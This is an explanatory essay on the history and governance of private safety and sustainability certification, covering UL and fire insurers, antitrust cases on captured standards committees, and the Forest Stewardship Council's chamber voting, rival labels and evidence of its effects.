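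Councils of outside experts had to approve UL's findings. In 1914 the main council had 22 members, including the head of the federal Bureau of Standards. UL cites the historian Scott Gabriel Knowles, who wrote *The Disaster Experts* (2011), among those who consider the councils important in the history of American risk prevention. It also describes their members as free of business conflicts of interest. They may well have had no stake in any particular switch or fire door, but many were prominent insurance underwriters, whose industry was affected by the results.

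City inspectors came to rely on the mark because, as Merrill had said, few of them could test equipment themselves. *Underwriters Laboratories (UL)*, a later encyclopedia entry, explains that only a government authority can approve a product for use, but that such authorities often require a test by UL or another laboratory first. This route to legal force differs from incorporation by reference because the law may require a laboratory's judgement about a product as well as compliance with a written standard.

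The mark spread further because manufacturers that assembled machines from other firms' parts wanted to buy those parts without testing each one. UL created a separate designation for components that had passed its tests. In the early 1920s, before the federal government took over air safety, UL also issued airworthiness certificates to 35 aircraft, whose owners needed the certificates to get insurance.

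The mark had less influence over ordinary shoppers. An electric iron introduced in 1912 sold well, although early models often started fires when people left the current on. According to Wernick, UL did not list a flat iron until 1926, when one with automatic temperature control passed its tests. UL was evidently willing to withhold its mark from a popular product for years, but households bought the irons anyway, and nobody with power over those sales required it.

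In workplaces, that power came from OSHA's rules for employers, early versions of which named UL and Factory Mutual as examples of acceptable laboratories. In 1988 OSHA created its present recognition programme, which opened the work to any laboratory that met its conditions, so manufacturers could satisfy the regulator without going to UL. The change reduced UL's control over testing more than its control over the rules, because rivals often test against UL's standards, as Intertek does with hair dryers.

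### The argument from insurers' losses

Why should anyone have expected a laboratory with commercial sponsors to test honestly? The usual explanation, which proposals for insurers to back the certification of AI systems have revived, runs as follows:

1. Fire insurers paid when insured buildings burned.
2. They therefore gained from knowing which equipment was likely to start fires.
3. Electrical fires were frequent, and investigators could often trace them to a particular fault.
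4. If the laboratory passed dangerous equipment, its sponsors would soon see the results in their claims.
5. The sponsors could then demand better tests or withdraw their money.
6. The laboratory therefore had a strong reason to test accurately.

There is good evidence for the third and fourth steps. Insurers kept records of burn-outs, so Merrill could tell the 1896 conference which kind of fault caused the most. From 1915 UL published a newsletter that reported fires and accidents with electrical causes, and it could also discover mistakes by retesting used products. By its own account, UL passed only about half of the products submitted around 1916.

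The second step is weaker than it seems. An insurer needs to know how likely a fire is, but it doesn't necessarily need fires to become rarer, because it can charge more for a dangerous building. It can even lose money on its policies for a time. Fire Engineering's *Fire Loss Management* points out that an insurer whose claims and costs come to 102% of its premiums can stay solvent on its investment income. Losses therefore give insurers more reason to want accurate tests than strict requirements.

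Insurers could also profit from research that made risks look high. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits UL, the National Board and similar bodies with making communities safer and enlarging the market for insurance. It adds that when critics attacked high premiums, these bodies' research produced risk assessments that supported the premiums and prevented further scrutiny. Policyholders would have had trouble challenging these assessments because the insurers held most of the records. The insurers were therefore not neutral, even though they paid for fire losses, but the research may still have been correct.

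Asbestos shows a more serious limit. The authorised history acknowledges that UL, the National Board and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It resisted fire, the danger that fire insurers covered, but it also killed people who inhaled its fibres while mining, making or removing it, usually decades later. Those deaths did not appear in fire claims, so the insurers' records could not have revealed the mistake. The authorised history argues that asbestos also saved many lives from fire. That may be true, but the argument from insurers' losses gives no reason to expect that anyone would have weighed those lives against the workers'.

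### After the insurers stopped paying

The insurers' direct support ended in 1916, according to Wernick, or in 1917, according to the authorised history. After that, manufacturers' fees funded UL. Surviving letters suggest that both sides had reasons to want the split. C. F. Shallcross of the National Board feared that lawsuits over UL's decisions would draw in the insurers. Merrill wanted UL to be free of what some outsiders saw as the National Board's agenda. He also objected to press notices that described the National Board's yearly contributions as large, because UL's published accounts did not support this, and the insurers had apparently been paying for less of the work than the public thought.

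The insurers no longer had any money to withdraw, so the fifth step of the argument formally failed at this point, but they kept a good deal of influence. A manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938, and insurers still decided how much weight to give the label. If they had stopped trusting it, it would have been worth much less to the manufacturers who paid for it. Manufacturers also had to pay whether their products passed or failed, so UL did not lose its fee by refusing a product, although it might lose the customer's later business.

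UL's dominance probably made it easier for UL to reject products, because manufacturers had few other laboratories whose mark would satisfy inspectors. But it also left manufacturers with little protection against high prices and delay. According to the later encyclopedia entry, testing a product commonly cost several thousand dollars in many industries and usually took about six months. Competition may have eased both problems, but it also made it easier for manufacturers to look for a more lenient certifier.

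UL's leaders also helped oversee the electrical code. Merrill was president of the NFPA around the time it took over the code in 1911. A. R. Small of UL chaired the committee responsible for the 1937 edition, according to Electrical Contractor's *Origin Story*, and three other UL presidents held a similar post. They knew as much about electrical fires as anyone in the country, but UL also gained customers whenever a code led inspectors to ask for tested equipment. UL did not announce until 2000 that it would have panels of consumer groups, manufacturers and regulators vote on its own standards.

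UL's legal form has also changed. It reincorporated as a non-profit in 1936, and in 1954 the tax authorities upheld that status because UL tested for public safety. In 2012 it moved testing and certification into a commercial company, now called UL Solutions, which remained under non-profit ownership. UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, when UL Standards & Engagement sold some of its shares in the company but kept control.

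The separation gives the standards writers their own organisation, with a public purpose. That organisation still depends financially on certification, because it still owns shares in UL Solutions. Outside shareholders now also have a claim on the profits, which grow when manufacturers buy more tests. These shareholders have some reason to want careful work, since they would lose money if a scandal discredited the mark. Fire insurers had a more direct reason, because they lost money on every insured building that burned, whether or not anyone blamed the laboratory.

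## How standards committees are captured

Committees write most of the rules that laboratories such as UL test against, and the firms that sell the products usually have seats on those committees. The firms can capture a standard by steering it away from its stated purpose and towards their own interests. But a rule that suits manufacturers isn't necessarily captured, because it may also be the safest one available. A committee that hasn't been captured can also write a dangerous rule out of ignorance.

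A standards committee is captured when interested firms control its decisions, or control what the people making them get to see. Expertise, lobbying and honest disagreement can all look like capture from outside. An engineer who tells a committee that a fuse overheats at 20 amperes is offering expertise if others can check her claim, even if her employer sells a rival fuse. A firm is lobbying when it tries to persuade people who remain free to refuse. People disagree honestly when they have the same evidence but differ over how much risk to accept or how much to spend on reducing it.

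One test for capture is whether the committee would have made the same decision on the same evidence without the votes of firms that gain from it. To be fair, the test should also exclude firms that would gain from the opposite decision. A decision that fails may still be right, but it depends on the votes of firms with money at stake.

### Steel against plastic

Electricians run wires through walls and floors inside pipes called conduit. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the NFPA to add a flexible plastic conduit made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC) to the *National Electrical Code*. Carlon's PVC conduit competed with steel. Unless the PVC conduit was added, Carlon could not sell it in most places where the code was law.

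The proposal went first to one of the NFPA's code-making panels. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in the later lawsuit, lists the groups that served on such panels and attended NFPA meetings, including manufacturers, the electricians' union, contractors, power companies, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories. The panel at first rejected the conduit, then approved it in December 1979. The members' annual meeting still had to confirm the decision. The NFPA had about 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote.

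Allied Tube & Conduit, a maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up enough new members to vote down plastic conduit. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, and other steel companies brought the total to 230. In the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument for *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, acknowledged that Allied's recruits included executives, sales agents and a sales director's wife. According to the Court's opinion, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. On 20 May 1980 the meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

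Without the 230 recruits, the vote would have been 164 for rejection and 390 against. The votes of Carlon's commercial allies would have to be excluded too, but the rejection would stand only if they had cast more than 226 of the 390. The panel, which drew on many interests, had also approved the product. The decision therefore very probably fails the test.

The decision to keep PVC conduit out of the code was less clearly wrong. Both lower courts accepted that there was scientific evidence of danger, because PVC can burn and give off toxic fumes. Carlon appealed to the NFPA's Standards Council and its board of directors, then asked for a temporary amendment, and lost each time. According to Frankel, the directors' doubts about safety were a serious reason for the last refusal. The code admitted the conduit in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. The steel companies may have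 been right about tall buildings, but their recruits' votes also helped to keep the conduit out of low ones.

### Why the Supreme Court refused immunity

Carlon sued in October 1981 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids firms from joining together to restrain trade unreasonably. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process and harmed competition. It also found that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal within the NFPA. It awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million.

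The trial judge set the verdict aside because he considered the NFPA "akin to a legislature". An appeals court reinstated the verdict. The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two in June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*.

Allied relied on a 1961 case in which railroads had run a deceitful publicity campaign to obtain laws against the trucking industry. The Supreme Court had held that the Sherman Act does not stop firms from jointly seeking legislation, even by reprehensible methods. Frankel's argument ran roughly as follows:

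1. Firms may join together to seek laws that hurt their competitors.
2. States and cities routinely turn the electrical code into law.
3. Influencing the code is therefore a way of seeking legislation.
4. So the Sherman Act does not apply to the packing of the meeting.

The second step was largely true. Frankel cited evidence that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments. But a justice pointed out that a legislature still had to decide to adopt it. Frankel also agreed, when asked, that under his view firms could influence the code unreasonably and remain immune.

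The Court rejected the third step. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that no government had given the NFPA any official authority, and that some of the people deciding had a financial motive to restrain trade. Courts presume that a government acts in the public interest but have no reason to presume the same of a rival manufacturer. The two agencies had made a similar argument in the appeals court, adding that Allied had conceded that the NFPA was private.

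The source of Carlon's losses also mattered. The damages before the Court were for sales Carlon lost because the lack of approval gave its conduit a bad name, even where builders could legally use it. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a LexPlug summary for law students, explains that the immunity does not cover harm caused directly by the private action. The Court did not decide whether Carlon could have recovered for sales it lost because governments had written the code into law.

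Brennan observed that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, which courts would normally view with suspicion under antitrust law. They tolerate such agreements because good standards can help buyers and promote competition. That justification depends on experts judging products on their merits, and on procedures that stop members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. The ruling still allowed industry to take part. Allied could argue vigorously from accurate scientific evidence and lobby legislators directly, but it could not fill the meeting with voters who shared its interest and still claim antitrust immunity. Allied had broken none of the NFPA's rules, so a body's own rules may be too weak to serve as a safeguard. The Court did not specify which procedures would be enough.

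### A letter on the society's stationery

Six years earlier, the Court had decided a case in which a competitor did not need to win a vote. A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode, so boilers carry a device that cuts off the fuel before that happens. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a much younger company, sold an electronic version with a short time delay and won over one of McDonnell & Miller's customers.

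The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit organisation with more than 90,000 members, published the boiler code, and many governments had written parts of ASME's codes into law. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), a McDonnell & Miller vice-president named James was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. The campaign against Hydrolevel took four steps:

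1. James and colleagues from his company met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin.
2. McDonnell & Miller wrote to ASME to ask whether a device with a time delay met the code. James had helped to draft the letter.
3. ASME passed the question to Hardin, who prepared an "unofficial response" that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. It went out on ASME's stationery over the signature of one of its employees.
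4. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the response to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel.

Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but customers remained wary even after a committee replied. It sued after James's part became public.

Hardin worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. An insurer that pays for boiler explosions should want accurate advice about boiler safety, as fire insurers should about wiring. Hardin may have believed what he wrote, but he still helped one manufacturer against another despite his employer's stake in safety. The full committee never voted on the letter, so a test for capture has to cover more than votes, including whether the decision would have been the same if interested firms had not framed the question, drafted the answer or chosen who would write it.

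ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the Court held it liable by six votes to three, because ASME's reputation gave the response its influence and ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would be encouraged to supervise its volunteers as little as possible, since it could escape liability by staying ignorant. After a new trial on damages, the parties settled for $4.75 million.

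### Foam that passed its test

Bias can also enter a standard through the choice of test. Plastics were spreading quickly through American buildings in the 1960s. Consumption rose from 3.5 billion pounds in 1955 to about 18 billion in the early 1970s, according to *A Report to the National Commission on Fire Prevention and Control*, which Anyos prepared for the industry's trade association. Manufacturers sold some plastic foam insulation as "self-extinguishing" based on small-scale tests. In one of these, a technician held a flame to a strip of foam a few inches long, and the foam qualified as self-extinguishing if it stopped burning before the flame reached a mark.

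The description could be accurate for the strip but badly misleading for a house. Heat escapes easily from a small sample in the open, but in a room with foam on the walls and ceiling, the burning surfaces heat one another and the fire can spread very fast. A test of foam alone also doesn't show how it burns alongside furniture or timber. British, American, German and Japanese tests defined terms such as "self-extinguishing" differently. A builder could learn little of this from a label, and a family living in the house might never see it.

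In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against manufacturers, their trade association (the Society of the Plastics Industry) and ASTM, which had published some of the fire tests. The FTC (1974) reported that it had provisionally accepted an order covering 26 manufacturers. The order restricted deceptive safety claims, required the companies to warn past and future buyers, and set up a $5 million research committee to develop reliable fire tests. In the same year the FTC proposed a wider rule on plastics and investigated several standards and certification organisations.

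Because the companies settled, no court decided whether this was capture. If nobody on the test committees knew how foam behaved in a full-sized room, the test was flawed because of ignorance, and taking away the manufacturers' votes would have changed nothing. If manufacturers did know, and kept the small test because it helped them sell foam, the standard was captured even if every member voted for it. An investigator couldn't tell which happened from the voting record, and would need to know who proposed the test, what evidence they had about real fires, and whether they shared it.

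### Seats, objections and appeals

Balanced membership is the most familiar remedy. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards, uses a rule of thumb that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a safety committee. That makes it hard for manufacturers to outvote everyone else. But it wouldn't have helped Carlon, because a mixed panel had already approved its conduit when the steel companies defeated it at an open meeting. The NFPA has since required members to belong for 180 days before they vote at such meetings. This prevents last-minute recruitment, though a company that plans ahead can still recruit voters.

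Balance also depends on how a committee classifies its members. A consultant may be classified as an independent expert while earning most of her income from manufacturers. A consumer group may hold a seat but have nobody who can interpret the test data. Even on a balanced committee, the chairman can still answer letters alone, as Hardin did.

Written objections help with some of these problems. ANSI's procedures require a committee to consider each objection, reply with reasons and tell the objector how to appeal. If the committee must also publish who drafted a text and who employs them, a reader can spot a conflict like James's much sooner. But the record contains only the objections that somebody knew enough to make. If no fire scientist was present when a committee adopted a small-scale foam test, the minutes might show complete agreement. A committee can also answer every objection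 in writing without changing the standard.

An appeal gives the loser a second hearing, preferably before people who had no part in the first decision. Carlon appealed several times, and the directors gave a safety-related reason, so its appeals were more than a formality. Yet the conduit stayed out of the code until 1984. A large company can survive such a delay more easily than a small one with a single product. Appeals also do little for people who don't know a committee has made a decision that affects them, such as the future tenants of a building.

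### What antitrust law can reach

Even if a committee lacks goodwill, the threat of triple damages gives standards bodies a reason to supervise their volunteers (*Hydrolevel*) and makes it riskier for companies to pack a meeting (*Allied Tube*).

Lawsuits are slow, however. The Supreme Court ruled eight years after the vote on Carlon's conduit, and four years after the code allowed it. Lawsuits are also rare compared with the number of standards. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission counted about 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations in the United States. Courts review only the few that injure someone with enough money and evidence to sue.

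A more basic limit is that antitrust law protects competition rather than safety. Carlon and Hydrolevel had lost sales, so they had a reason to sue and a loss they could measure. If steel and plastic manufacturers had agreed on a weak fire test that suited them both, no competitor would have had much reason to complain. The foam case came closer to this, since the danger fell on people inside the buildings, but the FTC could act because it also had powers against deception.

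Congress soon narrowed those powers. In December 1978 the FTC proposed a general rule for standards and certification. *Procedures for Standards and Certification Rulemaking* (Schroeder, 1981) reports that the FTC collected 1,200 written comments and heard 200 witnesses. But in 1980 Congress took away its power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices in this field. The FTC could still make rules against unfair competition and bring individual cases. Members of Congress suggested voluntary guidelines or the federal circular on consensus standards as alternatives, and the FTC never adopted the rule. The 1980 change removed the FTC's power to set rules in advance for cases like the foam one, in which a standard may mislead buyers without harming a competitor.

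In 2004, Congress passed a law that lets standards bodies limit their liability in lawsuits to actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they notify the government of their work. The law doesn't give the same protection to the companies that take part. That seems reasonable, since a company that packs a meeting expects to profit from it, while the standards body may have little to gain.

### When only the industry knows

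Industry members are usually defended on the grounds that they are often the only people who understand the technology. Competitors can be especially useful, because they have a reason to look for faults in each other's products. The steel companies had as strong a motive as anyone to find out how plastic conduit burned, and a committee that refused to hear them might have allowed it in tall buildings. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, warned in his *Allied Tube* dissent that the decision would discourage technically competent people from helping to write standards.

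Frankel went further and defended the packed meeting itself, telling the U.S. Supreme Court that it resembled ordinary democratic politics, which is not always elegant but works. The comparison is weak because voters have to live under the government they elect, while most of Allied's recruits had no particular connection with the buildings the code would govern. Allied had also paid for them to attend.

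White's worry is more serious, but it is a clearer reason to let the industry speak than to let it vote. The two agencies thought a company could generally present accurate technical information about a competitor's safety problems without breaking antitrust law. Separating speaking from voting is an old idea, since the plan put to the electrical conference of 1896 allowed manufacturers to speak but not vote on the rules.

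If companies can give evidence to a standards committee but can't vote, they may send less capable engineers, and the voting members may not understand what the engineers tell them. Companies can also leave out whatever hurts their case, though a committee can reduce this problem by demanding the underlying test data and paying someone else to repeat the tests.

The research committee that came out of the foam case offers a partial model. Its chairman, John Lyons, was a fire scientist at the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, and had worked for many years at Monsanto, a large chemical company. He knew how manufacturers made and tested plastics, but he no longer depended on one for his salary. People like him are easier to find in an established industry, where engineers have had time to retire, change employers or become professors. In a new industry, nearly everyone with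 the necessary knowledge may still work for the few companies whose products the committee judges.

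## Forest certification: shared voting power and rival labels

The steel companies could pack the NFPA's meeting in 1980 because every member had one vote and joining was easy. The same tactic would be nearly useless at the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which gives each interest group a set share of the votes. Campaigners, foresters and companies founded the FSC in 1993 and at first gave business interests only a quarter of the votes. Since 1996, business, environmental and social groups have each held a third.

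FSC's members agree on general principles for managing forests, and national groups turn these into detailed standards. Private certifiers inspect the forests and the sawmills, furniture makers and other firms that handle the wood. Each of these firms needs a "chain of custody" certificate to sell wood as FSC-certified.

### Three chambers, each in two halves

FSC's *Statutes* place every member in one of three chambers. Conservation groups join the environmental chamber; trade unions, development charities and many Indigenous organisations join the social chamber; and timber companies, retailers, certifiers and consulting firms join the economic chamber. In each chamber, members from richer countries (the "North") share half the votes and members from poorer countries (the "South") share the other half. Each of these six groups therefore has a sixth of the total vote, however many members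 it has. Individuals together hold at most 10% of the votes in any group, and organisations hold the rest.

If 200 timber companies joined, they would dilute one another's votes without changing the other chambers' share. They would also struggle to enter those chambers, which admit only non-profit organisations and individuals with matching interests. A timber company's consultant belongs in the economic chamber with her client. Applicants need the support of two existing members, and other members can challenge them.

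The assembly is supposed to seek consensus. If it votes, a motion needs a majority in every chamber and two thirds of the votes overall. Members with half the votes in one chamber, a sixth of the total, can therefore block any motion. The northern half of the economic chamber could do so alone if its members voted together.

FSC's board has four directors from each chamber, and certifiers and industry associations cannot sit on it. FSC tries to find money for members who can't afford to attend the assembly, with priority for those from the South.

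### How a motion with 74% of the vote failed

A sawmill can cheat by buying 100 cubic metres of certified wood and selling 150 cubic metres as certified. An auditor who sees only the sawmill's own books may not notice. In October 2022, at an assembly in Bali, FSC's members considered Motion 30, which proposed a system to track wood volumes across all certified companies. This would let FSC compare the sawmill's claimed sales with what its suppliers and customers reported.

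The percentages come from Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. Earthsight is a British non-profit group that investigates environmental crime, and it is one of FSC's harshest critics. It reports 74% support overall, 90% in the environmental chamber and 46% in the economic chamber. Because the chambers count equally, the social chamber's support, *s*, follows from (90 + 46 + *s*) ÷ 3 = 74, which gives about 86%. The motion therefore met three of its four conditions:

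- It had more than two thirds of all votes.
- It had a majority in the environmental chamber.
- It had a majority in the social chamber.
- It fell four points short of half in the economic chamber.

The motion would have passed if economic chamber members holding about 1.4% of the assembly's total votes had switched sides. FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that it failed but doesn't give the figures.

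The motion would have had about 88% support without the economic chamber, so the result depended on the votes of firms that would have had to submit to the new checks. This looks like capture, although nearly half of the chamber voted for the system, and opponents may have worried about its cost or about revealing their customers' names. The veto also gives companies a reason to join, since campaigners cannot impose a rule on them.

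The economic chamber more decisively blocked Motion 54, which would have required any company advertising a chain of custody certificate to handle at least some certified wood. According to Earthsight, 69% of all votes were in favour, but 74% of the economic chamber voted against. Earthsight also blames the chamber's veto for the defeat of Motion 5, which called for an independent review of performance at FSC's headquarters. But that motion also fell short of the required two-thirds overall, with 52% in favour, and would have reached only 59% if the economic chamber had split evenly.

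Campaigners can use the veto too. Motion 34 would have changed the grounds for expelling members, and Earthsight thought FSC's leaders wanted to use the change against groups that publicly criticised the scheme. The motion had 73% support in the economic chamber, but the social and environmental members rejected it.

The chambers can also agree on stricter rules. At an assembly in Malaysia in 2011, members voted unanimously to tighten the rules for "controlled wood", the uncertified wood that companies may mix with certified wood in some labelled products. Companies had been allowed to assess for themselves whether this wood came from risky sources. TTJ, a timber trade journal, reported that members had found serious deficiencies in the system and that FSC's national offices would take over the assessments.

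Agreement among the chambers doesn't guarantee that outsiders will approve. FSC had long refused to certify plantations on land cleared of natural forest after 1994. In Bali, all three chambers voted by large majorities to move the date to 2020, with 90% of the environmental chamber in favour. Supporters hoped companies wanting a certificate would have to compensate communities and repair the damage they had done. The Jakarta Post's *Fairness and equality for all in forest management certification* (2022) argued that the old date was unfair to Indonesia, where companies began growing plantations only after the 1990s. Plantations made up just 3.2% of the country's FSC-certified area. But the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, warned that the change could restore the label to two paper companies, APP and APRIL, which it said had cleared more than 2 million hectares of Indonesian rainforest.

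### Timber firms and landowners write their own rules

Many American timber companies disliked a scheme in which campaigners had so much power. In 1994 their trade association, the American Forest & Paper Association, adopted its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and soon made compliance a condition of membership. In SFI's early years the trade association controlled the rules, and companies reported on their own compliance.

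In Europe much of the opposition came from families that owned small woods. An inspection costs a small owner far more per tree than it costs a large company, and many families saw no reason to let international campaign groups judge how they managed land they had owned for generations. Landowners' associations founded PEFC in 1999 as Pan European Forest Certification, and it is now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its requirements, so landowners have much more control over the rules in their own country. It endorsed SFI in 2005 and is now the world's largest forest certification body, according to Speare-Cole (2026), in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing*.

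Campaigners had little influence inside these schemes, so they pressured the companies' customers. After protests at its shops, the American home-improvement chain Home Depot promised in 1999 to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to favour certified wood. IKEA, a founding member of FSC, set a target of buying all its new wood from FSC-certified sources by August 2020.

The timber industry also tried to win over buyers. For years the US Green Building Council's rating system, LEED, gave its credit for certified wood only to FSC products, so wood from a local SFI-certified forest did not count. In 2016, after long lobbying, the council opened a trial route to the credit for wood certified under SFI and other schemes.

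### Whether competition lowered or raised the rules

One common claim is that rival labels lower standards. A landowner who finds FSC too strict can switch to PEFC, so FSC has to relax its rules or lose the forest and the fees. Some of FSC's decisions fit this account. It originally required all the wood in a labelled product to come from certified forests, but in 1997 it began to allow mixtures, which made the label much easier for large paper and board mills to use but led to the problems with controlled wood.

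However, the timing is weak evidence that competition caused these changes. Even if it had had no rivals, FSC would have struggled to supply big retailers without mixtures, because certified forests were scattered and a mill draws on many of them. The vote on plantations is also hard to attribute to competition alone, since environmental members supported it partly to obtain compensation for past clearances.

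The opposite claim is that a strict scheme makes weaker ones stricter. SFI is the best example. It introduced outside audits, added conservation groups to its board, began tracking wood through the supply chain and became formally independent of the trade association in 2007. FSC already had versions of all of these, and buyers could ask why SFI did not. But campaigners were also threatening those buyers with bad publicity, so SFI might have changed less if FSC had existed without those campaigns.

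Competition appears to have made the schemes more alike in how they are run than in what they forbid. A timber company will accept an extra audit or board seat more readily than the loss of a profitable stand of old trees. The direction of change depends largely on buyers. If a retailer insists on FSC, other schemes have a reason to match it, but if the retailer accepts any certificate, suppliers have a reason to choose the cheapest.

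A strict scheme can also use weaker rivals as an excuse. FSC has defended its work in countries with corrupt forest agencies by saying that "there are only weaker alternatives". That may be true, but the same argument could justify certifying almost anyone.

### What certification did to forests

A certified forest may have been in good condition before anyone inspected it, as Collins Pine's was. To measure the effect of certification, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Most match certified forests with similar uncertified ones and compare how each group changed over time. Suppose yearly forest loss falls from 4% to 2% in the certified group and from 4% to 3% in the uncertified group. The estimated effect of certification is a reduction of one percentage point, because loss fell by the other point even without it.

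*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) used a version of this method on villages in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. It compared certified logging concessions (areas that companies lease for timber) with uncertified ones between 2000 and 2008. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. Villagers' dependence on firewood and their respiratory infections each fell by a third. Certification had no clear effect on fires, and it increased the area of small gaps inside the forest by about 4 square kilometres on average.

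*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), by Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, matched certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and followed both over time. It found that certification had no detectable effect on deforestation, either overall or in particular kinds of forest. Certification may still have had an effect that was too small to detect with their data.

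*Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation in the Congo Basin?* (Tritsch et al., 2020) reports the most dramatic figure. Between 2000 and 2010, deforestation was 74% lower in concessions with an approved management plan than in those without one. But local law required these plans as well as FSC, so FSC certification can't explain the whole difference. The benefit took years to appear and was greatest near villages and recently logged areas. The researchers suggest that companies with plans rotated their logging over long cycles and closed old roads, which kept out farmers and illegal loggers.

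Zwerts and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, analysed 1.3 million camera-trap photographs from 14 concessions in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. They recorded more mammals in the certified concessions, and the difference was largest for animals above 10 kilograms, including forest elephants and gorillas. They had no photographs from before certification, so some certified concessions may have had more animals to begin with. But certified companies are supposed to control hunting along their roads, and hunters prefer large animals, so a bigger difference among large animals is what one would expect if certification worked.

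The results differ partly because forests face different threats. A logging company can close a road or stop its workers from hunting, but it can do much less about a neighbour who wants land for cattle. Certification should also make more difference where uncertified companies behave badly than where the law already makes everyone follow a plan. Deforestation is an awkward measure for a scheme that permits logging, because satellites readily show a forest turning into a farm but can miss the damage when loggers remove the biggest trees and leave the rest.

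All four studies concern tropical countries, while most FSC-certified forest lies in colder ones. The evidence supports the conclusion that certification has helped in some tropical logging areas, but it doesn't show that a typical FSC-labelled plank came from a forest that certification had improved.

### Greenpeace International leaves

FSC's constitution depends on campaigners remaining members and voting. Greenpeace International (2018), a founding member, announced on 26 March that it would not renew its membership. It said it no longer trusted FSC alone to guarantee enough protection, particularly in countries with weak governance. It wanted FSC to publish maps of certified forests and the assessment reports so that outsiders could check them.

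According to ABC News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018), Greenpeace International also called FSC a "tool for forestry and timber extraction". FSC denied that it allowed deforestation but agreed that it was a tool for responsible forestry, which includes cutting trees. Timber companies and campaigners had always differed on this point. Many companies joined to show they could log a natural forest responsibly, while many campaigners hoped the scheme would help keep loggers out of the most valuable forests.

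Greenpeace International still advised companies that needed new wood fibre to buy products made entirely from FSC-certified wood and to make further checks of their own. Some of its national offices stayed in FSC, including those in Canada, the United States and New Zealand (FSC, 2018). FSC also said that other environmental organisations would keep the chamber system working as before.

The voting weights stayed the same because the environmental chamber has a third of the votes whoever its members are. But if the strictest groups leave, the remaining members may approve weaker rules by a comfortable majority, and the published result will look like broad environmental support.

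### Chairs from Ukraine, children's furniture from Siberia

In June 2020 Earthsight published an 18-month investigation into wood from the Ukrainian Carpathians. Ukrainian law restricts "sanitary" felling, the removal of sick or damaged trees, during a spring "silence period" when animals breed. Government inspectors had found that the state forestry enterprise at Velyky Bychkiv had illegally licensed such felling on more than 100 sites between April and June 2018. Earthsight traced beech from these forests to a furniture company that made nearly everything for IKEA. The forests and the company both had FSC certificates, and successive FSC audits had recorded none of the violations.

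Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020) includes FSC's reply and Earthsight's answers to it. FSC said the Ukrainian law banning logging during the "silence period" was ambiguous. Its certifiers, and the body that accredits them, took the ban to cover only areas designated by the local authority, and the logging had taken place elsewhere. Earthsight pointed out that the government's inspectors shared its own reading of the law, and that FSC had told Earthsight before publication that the silence period applied to all areas. FSC wrote to the Ukrainian authorities to ask for an interpretation.

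FSC's defence is hard to accept in full, given its earlier statement. Even if the certifiers had sincerely read the law differently, a careful audit report would have mentioned that a government agency thought the enterprise was breaking it. Ukrainian authorities later opened criminal proceedings against the enterprise, and IKEA asked FSC to audit its supply chain, according to Mongabay's *Ikea using illegally sourced wood from Ukraine, campaigners say* (2020). A critic of the enterprise told Mongabay that inspectors could have fined it only $20. With a fine that small, a threat to withdraw the certificate might have deterred the enterprise more than the law did.

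FSC also said it had terminated the certificates of 29 Ukrainian organisations and introduced a national standard that required companies to assess corruption risks, and that it planned to test blockchain technology for recording sales. Earthsight replied that all 29 were part of a single charcoal case, which journalists and campaigners had exposed first. It added that only 8 of the 43 certificates ever issued in Cameroon remained, and none of the three in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Those figures could mean that FSC eventually removes bad companies, that certifiers should never have approved them, or that some companies gave up their certificates.

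A year later Earthsight published a similar investigation of logging in Irkutsk, a Siberian province. It concluded that companies owned by a local politician, Evgeny Bakurov, had used illegal deals to harvest 2.16 million cubic metres of wood from protected forests over a decade. Much of the felling was again supposedly sanitary. The wood carried FSC certification, and some went to an Indonesian factory that made children's furniture for IKEA. FSC's audits had not mentioned the illegal logging, although Russian authorities had documented it.

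IKEA denied wrongdoing and said the wood was legal, but it had already dropped Bakurov's companies. It also banned sanitary-felled wood from Siberia and the Russian Far East. FSC told The Independent that it had audited a key supplier twice in response and found violations of its rules, and that the supplier had then asked to give up its licence.

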